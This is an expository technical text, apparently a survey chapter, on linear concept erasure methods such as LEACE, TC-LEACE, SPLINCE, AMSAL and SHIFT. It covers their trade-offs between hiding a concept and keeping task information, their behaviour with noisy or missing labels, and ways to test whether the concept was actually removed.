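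Without an association, all these conditions can hold together, but independence alone doesn't guarantee the others. Suppose all four combinations are equally common, and an eraser reduces each biography to a number that is 1 for male nurses and female surgeons and 0 for everyone else. The number alone gives no information about gender, but the number and the profession together determine it. LEACE can also leave gender differences within professions in this case, as it did with the grammatical number of nouns and verbs.

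### The cost to linear classifiers

The theorem also shows that, after LEACE, a linear classifier is most likely to confuse female nurses with male surgeons. Suppose that, within each gender, the average score of nurses is d higher than that of surgeons, and let b = t₁ − t₀. To make the overall means of women and men equal, LEACE must lower the women's scores by bd relative to the men's. The average female nurse is then (1 − b)d above the average male surgeon, while the average male nurse is (1 + b)d above the average female surgeon. In the biographies, where d is 2 and b is 0.6, these distances are 0.8 and 3.2.

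If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the AUROC for telling female nurses from male surgeons is

Φ((1 − b) Φ⁻¹(A))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and A is the AUROC for people of the same gender. For male nurses and female surgeons, 1 + b replaces 1 − b. With A = 0.90 and b = 0.6, the two values are about 0.70 and 0.98. Pairs of a female nurse and a male surgeon make up 64% of all nurse–surgeon pairs, and the reverse pairs only 4%. The overall AUROC therefore falls to about 0.77.

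Most of this harm falls on the people who fit the usual pattern. TC-LEACE avoids the forced shift, although it can still remove task information that lies along the directions it deletes.

### The chest radiographs

He and colleagues tested both erasers on their hospital radiographs, with pneumothorax as the task and the presence of a chest tube as the concept. In their scenario, a hospital shares image vectors so that others can detect pneumothorax, but doesn't want to reveal which patients have had a tube. Pneumothorax and chest tubes are strongly associated, with b at about 0.77. The vectors came from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest radiographs. The table shows AUROCs on new patients.

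| What the classifier predicts | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear classifier only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, all images, without being given the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

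TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the loss that LEACE caused for the linear pneumothorax classifier. The neural network lost little under either method, so most of the task information remained after LEACE, but in a form that linear classifiers couldn't use.

The third row measures conditional leakage, the information about the concept that remains among examples with the same task label. Both erasers left almost the same amount. TC-LEACE therefore made the vectors more useful for diagnosis without making the tube harder to detect, and neither method stopped a nonlinear attacker.

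TC-LEACE's linear guarantee also held only roughly on new patients. Among patients without a pneumothorax, the method had to estimate the tube's direction from about 100 images with a tube. When He and colleagues fitted TC-LEACE on the images to be released, a linear attacker scored 0.502 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.483 among those with one, both about chance.

The shift that the theorem predicts also appeared. Before erasure, the linear classifier ranked an image of a pneumothorax treated with a tube above an image with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube 95% of the time. This fell to 61% after LEACE and to 89% after TC-LEACE. Part of the original 95% came from the classifier using the tube as a shortcut, but TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on pairs of images without a tube (0.854 against 0.808).

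Two other image models gave similar results for the task, but conditional leakage was slightly higher after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, by 0.025 for one model and 0.023 for the other.

### Checks that miss the leakage

The LEACE vectors would have passed two common checks. The first is to train a linear probe for the tube on the same data used to fit the eraser. The probe scored exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees, so this check doesn't measure whether the tube can be detected in new patients or by nonlinear attackers.

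The second is to compare an attacker with someone who knows only the diagnosis. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of

½ + |b|/2

which is 0.886 here. The attacker who saw only the LEACE vectors scored 0.804, so the vectors appear to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis. But the attacker who also had the diagnosis could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, at 0.771. A score above 0.886 would have proved that the vectors leak something extra, but a score below it doesn't prove that they don't.

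The second check also makes TC-LEACE look worse than LEACE (0.857 against 0.804), because TC-LEACE is designed to keep information that can be inferred from the diagnosis. He and colleagues therefore recommend testing nonlinear attackers separately within each task group.

In tests, one defence proposed for medical images increased the leakage. The defence fits a regression that predicts each vector from the sensitive label, here the tube label, and subtracts the fitted part. A nonlinear attacker's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, and by 0.142 with another model. Because the method moves each vector by an amount that depends on its own tube label, it can add information about that label.

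### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

The radiographs provide only one level of association. To test others, He and colleagues chose 100 pairs of attributes from the CelebA photographs in advance, using one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept. Eighty-five pairs had enough images of every combination of the two attributes. The association ranged from zero to 0.684, with the highest value for smiling and high cheekbones. He and colleagues used four general-purpose image models.

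LEACE left 91.5–97.3% of the original conditional leakage, measured as the attackers' advantage over chance. Linear task classifiers performed only slightly worse, since most of the concept–task pairs were weakly associated. The table compares TC-LEACE with LEACE on the part of the loss in task AUROC that comes from pairs of people with different concept labels.

| Pairs, by strength of association | Average size of b | Change in the loss with TC-LEACE |
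|---|---|---|
| Strongest third | 0.226 | −0.020 to −0.022 |
| Middle third | 0.063 | About zero |
| Weakest third | 0.013 | +0.0003 to +0.0009 |

In the strongest third, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of this loss. In the weakest third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can delete two directions while LEACE deletes one.

Before the main experiment, He and colleagues predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce this loss on average over all the pairs. This part of their hypotheses failed because the reduction, though significant for each image model taken alone, was not significant after they corrected for running twelve tests (adjusted p-values of 0.056–0.109). The evidence for a benefit therefore comes from the radiographs and from the strongly associated pairs, which they had not planned to test separately.

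The formula for this part of the loss worked better. Using only AUROCs measured before erasure, it predicted the loss to within about 0.003 on average. On the radiographs, it overestimated the loss (0.146 predicted, 0.128 actual) because the group means were only roughly equal for new patients.

### When SPLINCE gives different results from LEACE

SPLINCE and LEACE delete the same subspace, so the theorem that covers mean projection and LEACE applies to them too. A linear classifier retrained without a penalty makes the same predictions after either method, because an invertible linear map converts one set of edited vectors into the other and retraining can adjust the weights to compensate. In the table of biographies, multiplying LEACE's remaining coordinate by (0.94, 1.56) gives SPLINCE's output. SPLINCE can therefore help only when people retrain with a penalty or don't retrain at all.

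*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* tests both cases. For the first, it resamples the biographies by gender and by whether the person is a professor, with no association between the two in the test set. After retraining with a penalty, SPLINCE had higher accuracy than LEACE when the association was strong, overall and for the worst combination of profession and gender. When the two labels agreed for 90% of people, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the covariance with the task, and mean projection kept 0.1%. SPLINCE's advantage disappeared with a very weak penalty, as the theorem predicts.

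On all 28 professions at their natural frequencies, SPLINCE made no measurable difference after retraining. Without retraining, accuracy was 81.1% for both SPLINCE and LEACE, compared with 78.4% for mean projection and 81.3% before erasure.

An independent comparison supports this. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, found the same worst-group accuracy for SPLINCE and LEACE on three of four datasets, and slightly lower accuracy for SPLINCE on the fourth. On Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which bird type is correlated with background, both reached only 13.7%. Training a transformation to separate the task from the concept before erasure raised both to about 74%. The choice of eraser mattered much less than how entangled the task and concept were beforehand.

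SPLINCE has more room to help in the second case, a frozen language model. One experiment tried to remove stereotyped gender while keeping factual gender, using a separate score for each. The prompts began with a profession, such as "The plumber wanted that", and the researchers measured how much each score changed the odds that the model would continue with *he* rather than *she*, with 1 meaning no effect.

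| Model | Stereotype: before, LEACE, SPLINCE | Factual gender: before, LEACE, SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59, 0.85, 0.79 | 15.71, 12.14, 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84, 0.88, 0.81 | 20.20, 16.32, 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98, 0.88, 0.82 | 19.02, 7.68, 13.43 |

SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE in all three models. But the effect of factual gender still changed, growing by more than half in two models and shrinking in the third. Preserving a covariance doesn't ensure that a frozen model responds to it as before. Both methods also pushed the stereotype effect slightly past 1, leaving a weak effect in the opposite direction.

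The other experiment used Winobias, a set of sentences that each contain two professions and a pronoun. The model had to name the profession the pronoun referred to, and the concept was whether the right answer matched a gender stereotype. SPLINCE raised accuracy more than the other erasers in two of the three Llama models, especially on sentences that went against the stereotype. In Llama 2 7B, though, accuracy fell as the researchers applied SPLINCE to more layers. They suggest this may be because the task label could be any of 40 professions, so SPLINCE had many covariances to preserve.

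### Results for joint subspace estimation

Holstege and colleagues trained on data where the task and concept labels agreed in 90% of cases, then tested on data where the labels were not associated. The table shows the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of labels.

| Dataset | Task and concept | No erasure | INLP | LEACE | Joint subspace estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird, background | 72.4% | 71.8% | 61.1% | 87.8% |
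| CelebA | Blond hair, sex | 55.3% | 57.4% | 59.6% | 74.4% |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, "!!" at the end | 49.7% | 48.1% | 67.6% | 63.4% |

Joint subspace estimation did much better than LEACE on the photographs but worse on the text. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning BERT makes the task and concept overlap in its vectors, which would violate the assumption that the two are at right angles.

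The Waterbirds results also show the shift that He and colleagues later explained. Without erasure, accuracy was lowest for the rare combinations of bird and background, at 73% and 77%. After LEACE, accuracy for the rare combinations rose to 91% and 95%, but it was only 61% and 79% for the common ones.

Holstege and colleagues also ran a version of Kumar and colleagues' check, in which an eraser shouldn't affect a classifier that never learned to use the concept. On MultiNLI, joint subspace estimation was the only eraser tested that didn't reduce the classifier's accuracy. In simulations, it still outperformed the others when the true directions met at 75 degrees instead of 90, although it removed a little of the task and left a little of the concept. It did worse with strong correlation and small samples, because the best-fitting directions in the sample could then differ from the true ones.

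All these tests used data in which the concept wasn't associated with the task, which favours an eraser that preserves task information. They don't measure what someone could infer about the concept when the association remains. None of these studies compares joint subspace estimation directly with TC-LEACE.

### Choosing a target

The choice depends on who will use the vectors and on whether the association is acceptable.

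| Eraser | Labels needed | Guarantee on the fitting data | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Z | Equal means overall | Hiding Z from linear predictors when the task is unknown or the association is unwanted |
| SPLINCE | Z and W | Equal means overall, same covariance with W | The same aim in a frozen model that still has to perform a known task |
| Joint subspace estimation | Z and W together | None for the group means | Removing a feature whose link with the task is an accident of the data |
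| TC-LEACE | Z and W together, with examples of every combination | Equal means within each task group | Sharing vectors with people who are allowed to know W |

SPLINCE uses the two covariances separately, so in principle Z could come from one set of examples and W from another. TC-LEACE needs both labels for each person, and enough people with each combination of labels to estimate a direction within each task group.

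### Keeping an unfair association

The main objection to protecting the task is that the task label may itself be unfair. After TC-LEACE, the covariance with the concept is

Cov(r(X), Z) = (r₁ − r₀) Cov(r(X), W)

where r₁ and r₀ are the shares of people with Z = 1 in the two task groups. TC-LEACE therefore preserves the association between the labels by design.

Suppose a company's managers promoted 80% of the men and 20% of the women, although the men and women did equally good work. If W records who was promoted, TC-LEACE makes promoted women and promoted men look alike to a linear model, and does the same for those who weren't promoted. But the women's average score stays below the men's by 0.6 times the gap in average score between promoted and unpromoted employees. A model trained on these vectors can learn the managers' discrimination through W. Joint subspace estimation has the same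 weakness if it assigns the direction that predicts promotion to the task.

LEACE and SPLINCE would both remove the difference in average scores, but SPLINCE would preserve the covariance with promotion by giving promoted women and promoted men different scores. He and colleagues compare guardedness over the whole population to *demographic parity*, a fairness standard that requires the same distribution of predictions in each group. They compare guardedness within task groups to *equalized odds*, which requires this only among people with the same true label. Equalized odds is a reasonable standard only if people trust the label.

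Removing the whole association can also do harm when the association is real. He and colleagues warn that erasing race or sex from medical vectors across the whole population would also suppress true differences in how common a disease is. In the radiographs, LEACE made pneumothorax hardest to detect in the patients with a tube, so they are the ones who could be harmed. There is a good case for keeping the association when the task label is a diagnosis that doctors have confirmed. The case is much weaker when the label is past promotions, and a fairer measure of people's work would be a better label.

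## Can the target be defined with few, noisy or no labels?

Noisy labels can define the target just as well as correct ones if the errors are random and there is enough data. Missing labels are a harder problem. An algorithm can guess them, or a person can inspect the model and choose what to delete, but either approach can pick the wrong target.

### Random errors

Let Z be each person's true label and Z̃ the recorded one. Suppose the record gives 1 to a share a of the people with Z = 0, and 0 to a share b of those with Z = 1, and that these rates depend on nothing else about the person. (*Unconfused Ultraconservative Multiclass Algorithms* (2014), which trains classifiers on mislabelled data, also assumes noise that is uniform within each class.) The average recorded label is then

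E[Z̃ | X, Z] = a + (1 − a − b)Z

The constant a doesn't vary with X, so

Cov(X, Z̃) = (1 − a − b) Cov(X, Z)

The errors shorten the cross-covariance but keep it on the same line. With unlimited data, LEACE and mean projection therefore return the same eraser as they would with the correct labels, and that eraser makes the true groups' means equal. This holds even if most of the labels are wrong, because reversing the cross-covariance doesn't change the line that the eraser removes. The labels are useless only if a + b = 1.

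For a concept with several values, labelling errors multiply the cross-covariance by a matrix of error rates. The erased subspace stays the same if that matrix has an inverse. If annotators can't tell two of the values apart and choose between them at random, the subspace loses a direction.

The cost is that the eraser needs more data, since the errors shrink the difference between the means but not the sampling error. For two groups of equal size with the same error rate a, the squared distance left between the true means is about

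4(d − 1) / (n(1 − 2a)²)

With 10,000 vectors of 768 numbers and 20% of the labels wrong, the true class means end up about 0.92 apart after erasure, compared with 0.55 when all the labels are correct. Reducing the gap to 0.55 would take about 28,000 examples. With 40% of the labels wrong, matching the result from correct labels would take 25 times as much data.

False alarms do more harm when the concept is rare. Suppose 10% of examples have the concept, and the labels wrongly assign it to 10% of the others. Nearly half of the examples labelled as having the concept are then false alarms, and the eraser needs about 2.1 times as much data as it would with correct labels. If the labels instead miss 10% of the real cases, the eraser needs only about 12% more data.

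### Errors that depend on another feature

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 biographies, 250 for each combination of gender and profession, and the correct labels give a difference in means of (2, 0). If an annotator labels 100 of the 250 female surgeons as male and makes no other errors, the biographies labelled female average (1, 0.25) and those labelled male average (−0.67, −0.17). The difference in means then points 14 degrees away from the gender axis, towards nursing.

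Deleting that direction leaves the true means of women and men 0.49 apart, and more data with the same kind of error would not help. If the 100 errors had been spread evenly over the four combinations, the direction would have stayed on the gender axis. The overall error rate is 10% in both cases, so someone would have to check a sample of labels within each profession to find out whether the errors are harmless.

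Errors of this kind are especially concerning when language models write the labels, because a model may rely on the same stereotypes that people want to erase. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which studies noisy concept labels in image classifiers, says the noise in such labels still needs systematic study.

### Labels that nobody has matched to people

Sometimes people know how common each value is but not who has it. For example, a company might know from an anonymous survey what share of its applicants are women. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023), in *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations*, introduced an algorithm for this case called AMSAL. It starts by assigning the values to people at random, then alternates between two steps:

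1. Compute the cross-covariance between the representations and the assigned values, and find the directions along which they vary together most.
2. Reassign the values to fit people's positions along those directions as closely as possible, while keeping the number of people with each value within 20–30% of what the known shares imply.

For a binary attribute, AMSAL's first step finds the difference between the means of the two assigned groups, and its second step gives one label to the people furthest in that direction. AMSAL runs for up to 100 rounds from each of three random starts and keeps the result with the strongest covariance. It then uses SAL to delete the directions it found. INLP can replace SAL for this removal, using the assigned labels.

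Shao and colleagues argue that if the representations are linked to the attribute, the correct matching will very probably have a stronger covariance than a random one. But a wrong matching could have an even stronger covariance. If the professions in the balanced biographies were at ±2 instead of ±1, a split by gender would put the means 2 apart, while a split by profession would put them 4 apart. AMSAL would then favour the split by profession and delete profession instead of gender.

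On the real biographies, the results depended on how clearly the vectors separated women from men. The table shows the accuracy of profession predictions and the gap between the sexes for vectors from BERT and from FastText, a simpler word-vector model.

| Vectors | Eraser | No erasure | Correct labels | Labels guessed by AMSAL's matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SAL | 79%, 0.20 | 79%, 0.18 | 79%, 0.18 |
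| BERT | INLP | 79%, 0.20 | 68%, 0.08 | 67%, 0.09 |
| FastText | SAL | 77%, 0.20 | 76%, 0.12 | 74%, 0.17 |
| FastText | INLP | 77%, 0.20 | 74%, 0.09 | 73%, 0.21 |

The matching labelled 85% of people correctly with BERT but only about 55% with FastText. The errors aren't random, because the algorithm assigns labels based on the vectors, so they can change the direction of the difference in means as well as shrink it. If they were random and equally common for both sexes, 85% accuracy would preserve 70% of the difference, and 55% would preserve only 10%. *K*-means, a standard clustering method that ignores the known shares, labelled everyone correctly with BERT.

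On a stereotype test for BERT, where the ideal score is 50, AMSAL improved the gender score from 57.3 to 54.2 but slightly worsened the scores for race and religion. Correct labels didn't help with race and religion either.

AMSAL failed on tweets where the task was to predict sentiment and the attribute to remove was race, as inferred from dialect. Both labels were split evenly, so chance was about 50%. AMSAL's guessed labels matched race in only 55–59% of cases but matched sentiment in 74–76%, so it had mostly found sentiment instead of race. It reduced sentiment accuracy from 77% to 52% and widened the gap between the races from 0.14 to 0.17. With the correct labels, SAL kept accuracy at 76% and narrowed the gap to 0.11.

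Shao and colleagues then changed the sentiment split to 80–20 and left race at 50–50. They report that the algorithm could then tell the two apart fairly consistently, and the gap fell from 0.06 to 0.04. But the sentiment F-score also fell, from 0.66 to 0.49, close to the 0.44 from always giving the same answer. Knowing the shares therefore helps to identify the attribute, but here it did not prevent most of the loss in sentiment performance.

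A few real labels can help more. In one version, the researchers used correct labels for 20% of the examples to choose among the candidate matchings. On the evenly split tweets, INLP then kept accuracy at 75% and narrowed the gap to 0.08, but SAL still did badly, with 57% accuracy and a gap of 0.29. When there are no real labels, Shao and colleagues recommend comparing the guessed labels with the task labels, because close agreement is a sign that erasure will hurt performance on the task.

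### Deleting features that a person judges irrelevant

A person can also choose the target by inspecting the model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced a method called SHIFT that works this way. It relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns, without labels, to approximate a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢvᵢ

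Here b is a constant vector, vᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how active that feature is on the input. Most of the fᵢ are zero. People can often name what a feature responds to, such as female pronouns.

SHIFT first estimates how much each feature contributes to a classifier's accuracy. A person then looks at the texts that most activate each important feature, and at the words that the feature makes the model more or less likely to predict. They zero out the features they consider irrelevant to the task, and can then retrain the classifier.

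Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on a classifier for the language model Pythia-70M. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so the labels could not distinguish gender from profession. The classifier relied on 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

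| Method | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

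Choosing features by human judgement worked as well as choosing them with gender labels, and better for the worst group. The researchers couldn't apply SHIFT to individual neurons, because they could interpret almost none of them.

These figures show that the classifier mostly stopped relying on gender, but not that gender is gone from the representation, which is the goal of LEACE. The judgements also drew on outside information, because the researchers interpreted the features using a large general collection of text. That text presumably includes unlabelled examples of female professors and male nurses.

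### Simpler methods and larger models

A later post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that this test is too easy. Of the 55 deleted features, 10 belong to the model's first layer of word vectors, which come before the model has processed any context. Deleting only those 10 gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were deleted.

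The post also tried removing pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training a new classifier. Accuracy was 93.7%, and 89.2% in the worst group, which matches SHIFT with retraining, but this classifier read an earlier layer than the SHIFT experiment used. On SHIFT's layer, accuracy was 86.5%. Deleting words requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT can reveal an unwanted feature that nobody had thought of. The biographies don't test that advantage, since the researchers already knew about gender.

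*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on two larger models. Each cell shows overall accuracy, then accuracy in the worst group.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 69.6%, 4.1% | 70.8%, 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 72.8%, 43.7% | 77.1%, 67.9% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 94.2%, 92.4% | 96.0%, 90.3% |
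| Probe on a few dictionary features | 90.5%, 87.5% | 95.0%, 91.0% |
| Classifier limited to a list of named concepts | 90.1%, 86.8% | 94.7%, 91.5% |

SHIFT did very well on these models with retraining, but much worse without it. The two simpler methods came close on the smaller model and did about as well on the larger one. Yin and colleagues also found the important features by sparse regression instead of estimating the effect of changing each one. On Gemma-2-9B, this took 107 seconds instead of 908 and gave slightly better accuracy, although a person still had to pick the gender features.

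### Automating the judgement

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person in two ways. Both methods score each feature by multiplying how strongly its direction moves a probe by how much its average activity differs between the two groups.

The first version ranks features by their effect on the biased classifier, then shows a language model the texts and words most associated with each one. The model rates from 0 to 4 how closely the feature relates to each concept, and features rated as unrelated to profession are deleted. The second version ranks features by their effect on a probe trained to predict gender and deletes the top ones. This is faster, but it again requires gender labels, and it needs data in which gender and profession differ.

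After the researchers refined the instructions on 60 hand-labelled examples, the language model's agreement with a person was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model tended to rate features 0 when they were related to a concept. If it does this to a profession feature, the method deletes information the task needs. Even so, autoencoders' scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81, so the filter didn't much change which autoencoders did best.

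*Less is Enough* (2026) reports more encouraging figures from another use of sparse autoencoders. A language model selected features as relevant to a task, and human annotators confirmed 84–86% of them and rejected only 4–6%. The annotators checked only the selected features, so these figures don't measure how many relevant ones the model missed. In erasure, a missed feature can leave part of the concept in place.

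Some evidence suggests that such judgements are informative. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026), blocking features judged to be artefacts improved a hospital model's predictions of death, while blocking the same number of mortality-related features made the predictions worse.

Judging features takes far less work than labelling examples, since SHIFT needed only 67 decisions regardless of the dataset's size. But each decision matters more, because a wrong one keeps or deletes a whole feature, and there may be too few decisions for errors to average out. Among 10,000 labels, a single error barely moves a group mean, and random errors partly cancel out. People can also estimate the error rate of labels by rechecking a random sample, whereas the right decision is harder to determine for a feature that responds to both gender and profession.

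### Dictionaries that split or merge the concept

People can choose only from the features in the dictionary, and these may not match the concept. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called *feature absorption*. Because training favours using few features at once, a dictionary may contain one feature for "pig" and another for "mammal except pig", instead of one for "mammal". A feature for words starting with S might respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. If a gender feature had such gaps, a person could correctly identify it as a gender feature and delete it, but gender would remain wherever another feature had absorbed it.

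A concept can also be spread over many features. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, deleted the 20 features most closely tied to gender for four pairs of professions. This closed only 0.3–6.6% of the accuracy gap between a biased classifier and one trained on balanced data. SHIFT closed about 86% of the gap in the original experiment, by the same measure. But it deleted 55 features from many parts of the model, while Gadgil and colleagues edited one layer. Their result was worst when they pooled eight dictionaries trained from different random starts, probably because the pool contained many near-copies of each gender feature, all of which would have to be deleted.

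Retraining the dictionary also changes its features. For large dictionaries of three language models, Gadgil and colleagues found an average cosine of only 0.20–0.37 between each feature and its closest match in other training runs. Two people who make equally good judgements could therefore delete quite different directions because their dictionaries started from different random numbers.

Other features merge several concepts. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) looked for features that predict a language model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions and found that many were entangled with the format, topic or structure of the answers. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found that different concepts can activate the same feature to overlapping degrees, so deleting the feature affects them all. It proposes suppressing a feature strongly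 only when its activation is at a level distinctive of the target.

Rare concepts may have no feature in the dictionary. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) address this by using a few examples to retrieve text similar to the data of interest, then training the dictionary further on that text. With five biographies as the examples, this raised SHIFT's worst-group accuracy by 12.5%. However, they used gender labels from balanced data to choose which features to delete, and SHIFT was designed to avoid using such labels. Some dictionaries are now trained with labels too. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) describes SAEmnesia, a method for image generators that uses supervision to concentrate a concept in fewer features.

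## How can one tell whether the intended concept was removed?

People usually check an eraser by training a linear probe to predict the label from the edited vectors, and they report that the concept is gone if the probe scores at chance. But on the data used to fit the eraser, the probe would score at chance whatever the labels meant, as it did when He and colleagues tested LEACE on chest tubes.

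Suppose someone fits LEACE to the 1,000 biographies in which gender and profession agree for 80% of people, but the column headed "gender" mistakenly contains profession. LEACE then returns g − 0.6p, and a linear probe for that column scores at chance. But g − 0.6p is positive for every woman and negative for every man, so a linear classifier can still identify everyone's gender.

### New examples with the same kind of label

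Testing on new examples shows whether the eraser generalises, but it can't reveal that the labels mark the wrong concept if the new labels come from the same source. In the example of 1,000 authors whose dialect label stood in for race, a linear probe for dialect would score at chance after LEACE on any number of similar authors. But if the authors reported their own race, a linear probe for race would be right every time, because the edited name coordinate is still lower for every white author than for any Black author.

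Bolukbasi and colleagues, who produced the first debiased word vectors, measured a word's gender bias along the same direction that they projected out. Their measure would therefore show no bias after the edit even if gender information remained in other directions. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested for remaining gender information in other ways. They clustered the edited vectors of the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, as measured before the edit, into two groups. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

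These two tests change the detection method, but their labels still come from the *he*–*she* direction. Gonen and Goldberg's third test is more independent because it uses lists of names and topic words from an earlier study. In that test, male and female names still differed significantly in their association with career and family words.

### A correct edit that fails the test

The usual check can also reject a good edit. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* gives the example of a language model with two coordinates, one encoding grammatical number and the other encoding whether the verb is *walk* or *go*. In the imagined text, *walk* occurs only in the plural and *go* only in the singular.

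| Word | Actual frequency | Frequency if number and verb were independent |
|---|---|---|
| *walk* (plural) | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| *walks* (singular) | 0 | 0.21 |
| *go* (plural) | 0 | 0.21 |
| *goes* (singular) | 0.70 | 0.49 |

Deleting the number coordinate is the right edit, but the remaining verb coordinate still carries 0.88 bits of information about number, exactly as much as the vector did before the edit. Bringing this to zero would require deleting the verb coordinate too, which would leave nothing in the vector.

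The paper addresses this by measuring information as if the two parts were independent, as in the last column. There, 70% of the uses of each verb are singular, so knowing the verb reveals nothing about number, and the correct edit passes. To apply this to a real model, the researchers split each vector into the part inside the candidate subspace and the remainder. They combine the remainder from one context with the subspace parts from other contexts, and average the model's next-word predictions. The model would never produce these combined vectors by itself. The researchers don't need to train a probe, because the model's predictions show what each part contributes.

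They define four criteria on this basis and score each as a ratio, where 1 is ideal. The table shows scores for the one-dimensional subspaces that LEACE finds for verbal number in English and grammatical gender in French.

| Criterion | Meaning | Number, GPT-2 | Number, Llama 2 | Gender, French GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The remainder contains nothing about the concept | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
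| Encapsulation | The subspace contains everything about the concept | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Stability | The remainder keeps all other information about the next word | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Containment | The subspace contains no other information about the next word | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

(A score can slightly exceed 1 because its numerator uses the independent pairing and its denominator uses the real one.)

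For English number, LEACE did almost no damage to other information but left about a quarter of the number information behind. The erasure score for GPT-2 is 0.69 with the real pairing and 0.78 with the independent one, so correlation explains part of the apparent failure to erase. For Llama 2, the two scores are nearly equal. The researchers can't tell whether the rest remains because correlated features interfered with LEACE or because the models encode number nonlinearly.

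The subspace can also be used to control grammatical number. Inserting a singular or plural part into it made both English models choose the matching verb form almost as reliably as they had originally chosen the correct one. The same intervention failed for French gender. The researchers attribute this to the French model being smaller and trained on less data, and they note that smaller English models also did worse on number.

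These criteria don't yet help to find a better subspace, because optimising them directly would take too much computation. They also depend on labels. The researchers define each concept by lists of word pairs such as *walks* and *walk* and ignore context, although *walked* can be singular or plural depending on context. Such a list is close to what people mean by verbal number, but the paper's list of positive and negative adjectives is a much looser match for opinions about restaurants.

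### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) call an edit *complete* if it fully changes the target property and *selective* if it leaves other properties alone. They measure both with *validation probes*, which they train on different examples from those used to fit the edit.

Canby and colleagues tested this on BERT, with sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the property to preserve was the number of the noun just before the blank ("keys"). These two are correlated in ordinary text, so a probe for one could partly rely on the other. They therefore selected the validation probes' training examples so that the two properties were independent. They left the correlation in the data used to fit the edits, since people who use these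 methods often can't remove it.

For an edit that removes a two-valued property, the ideal is a validation probe that gives each value a probability of 50%. If p is the probability it gives to "plural", then

completeness = 1 − 2|p − ½|

For an edit meant to remove a property, completeness is 0.4 if the probe is still 80% sure of either value. For an edit that switches the property to its other value, completeness is the probability the probe assigns to the new value. Selectivity compares the probe's prediction for the other property before and after the edit, and is 1 if the prediction doesn't change. For example, if the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 90% to 70%, the change is 0.2 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is about 0.78.

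*Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but useless, so its reliability is very low. The table shows each method at its most reliable setting in BERT's last layer.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
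| RLACE | Removes number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Switches number, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three gradient-based methods | Switch number, nonlinearly | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves each vector to the opposite side of the classifiers' boundaries, much as Hao and Linzen did. The gradient-based methods change a vector until a small neural network predicts the other value. These methods were the most reliable in layers 1–9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10–12. The removal methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

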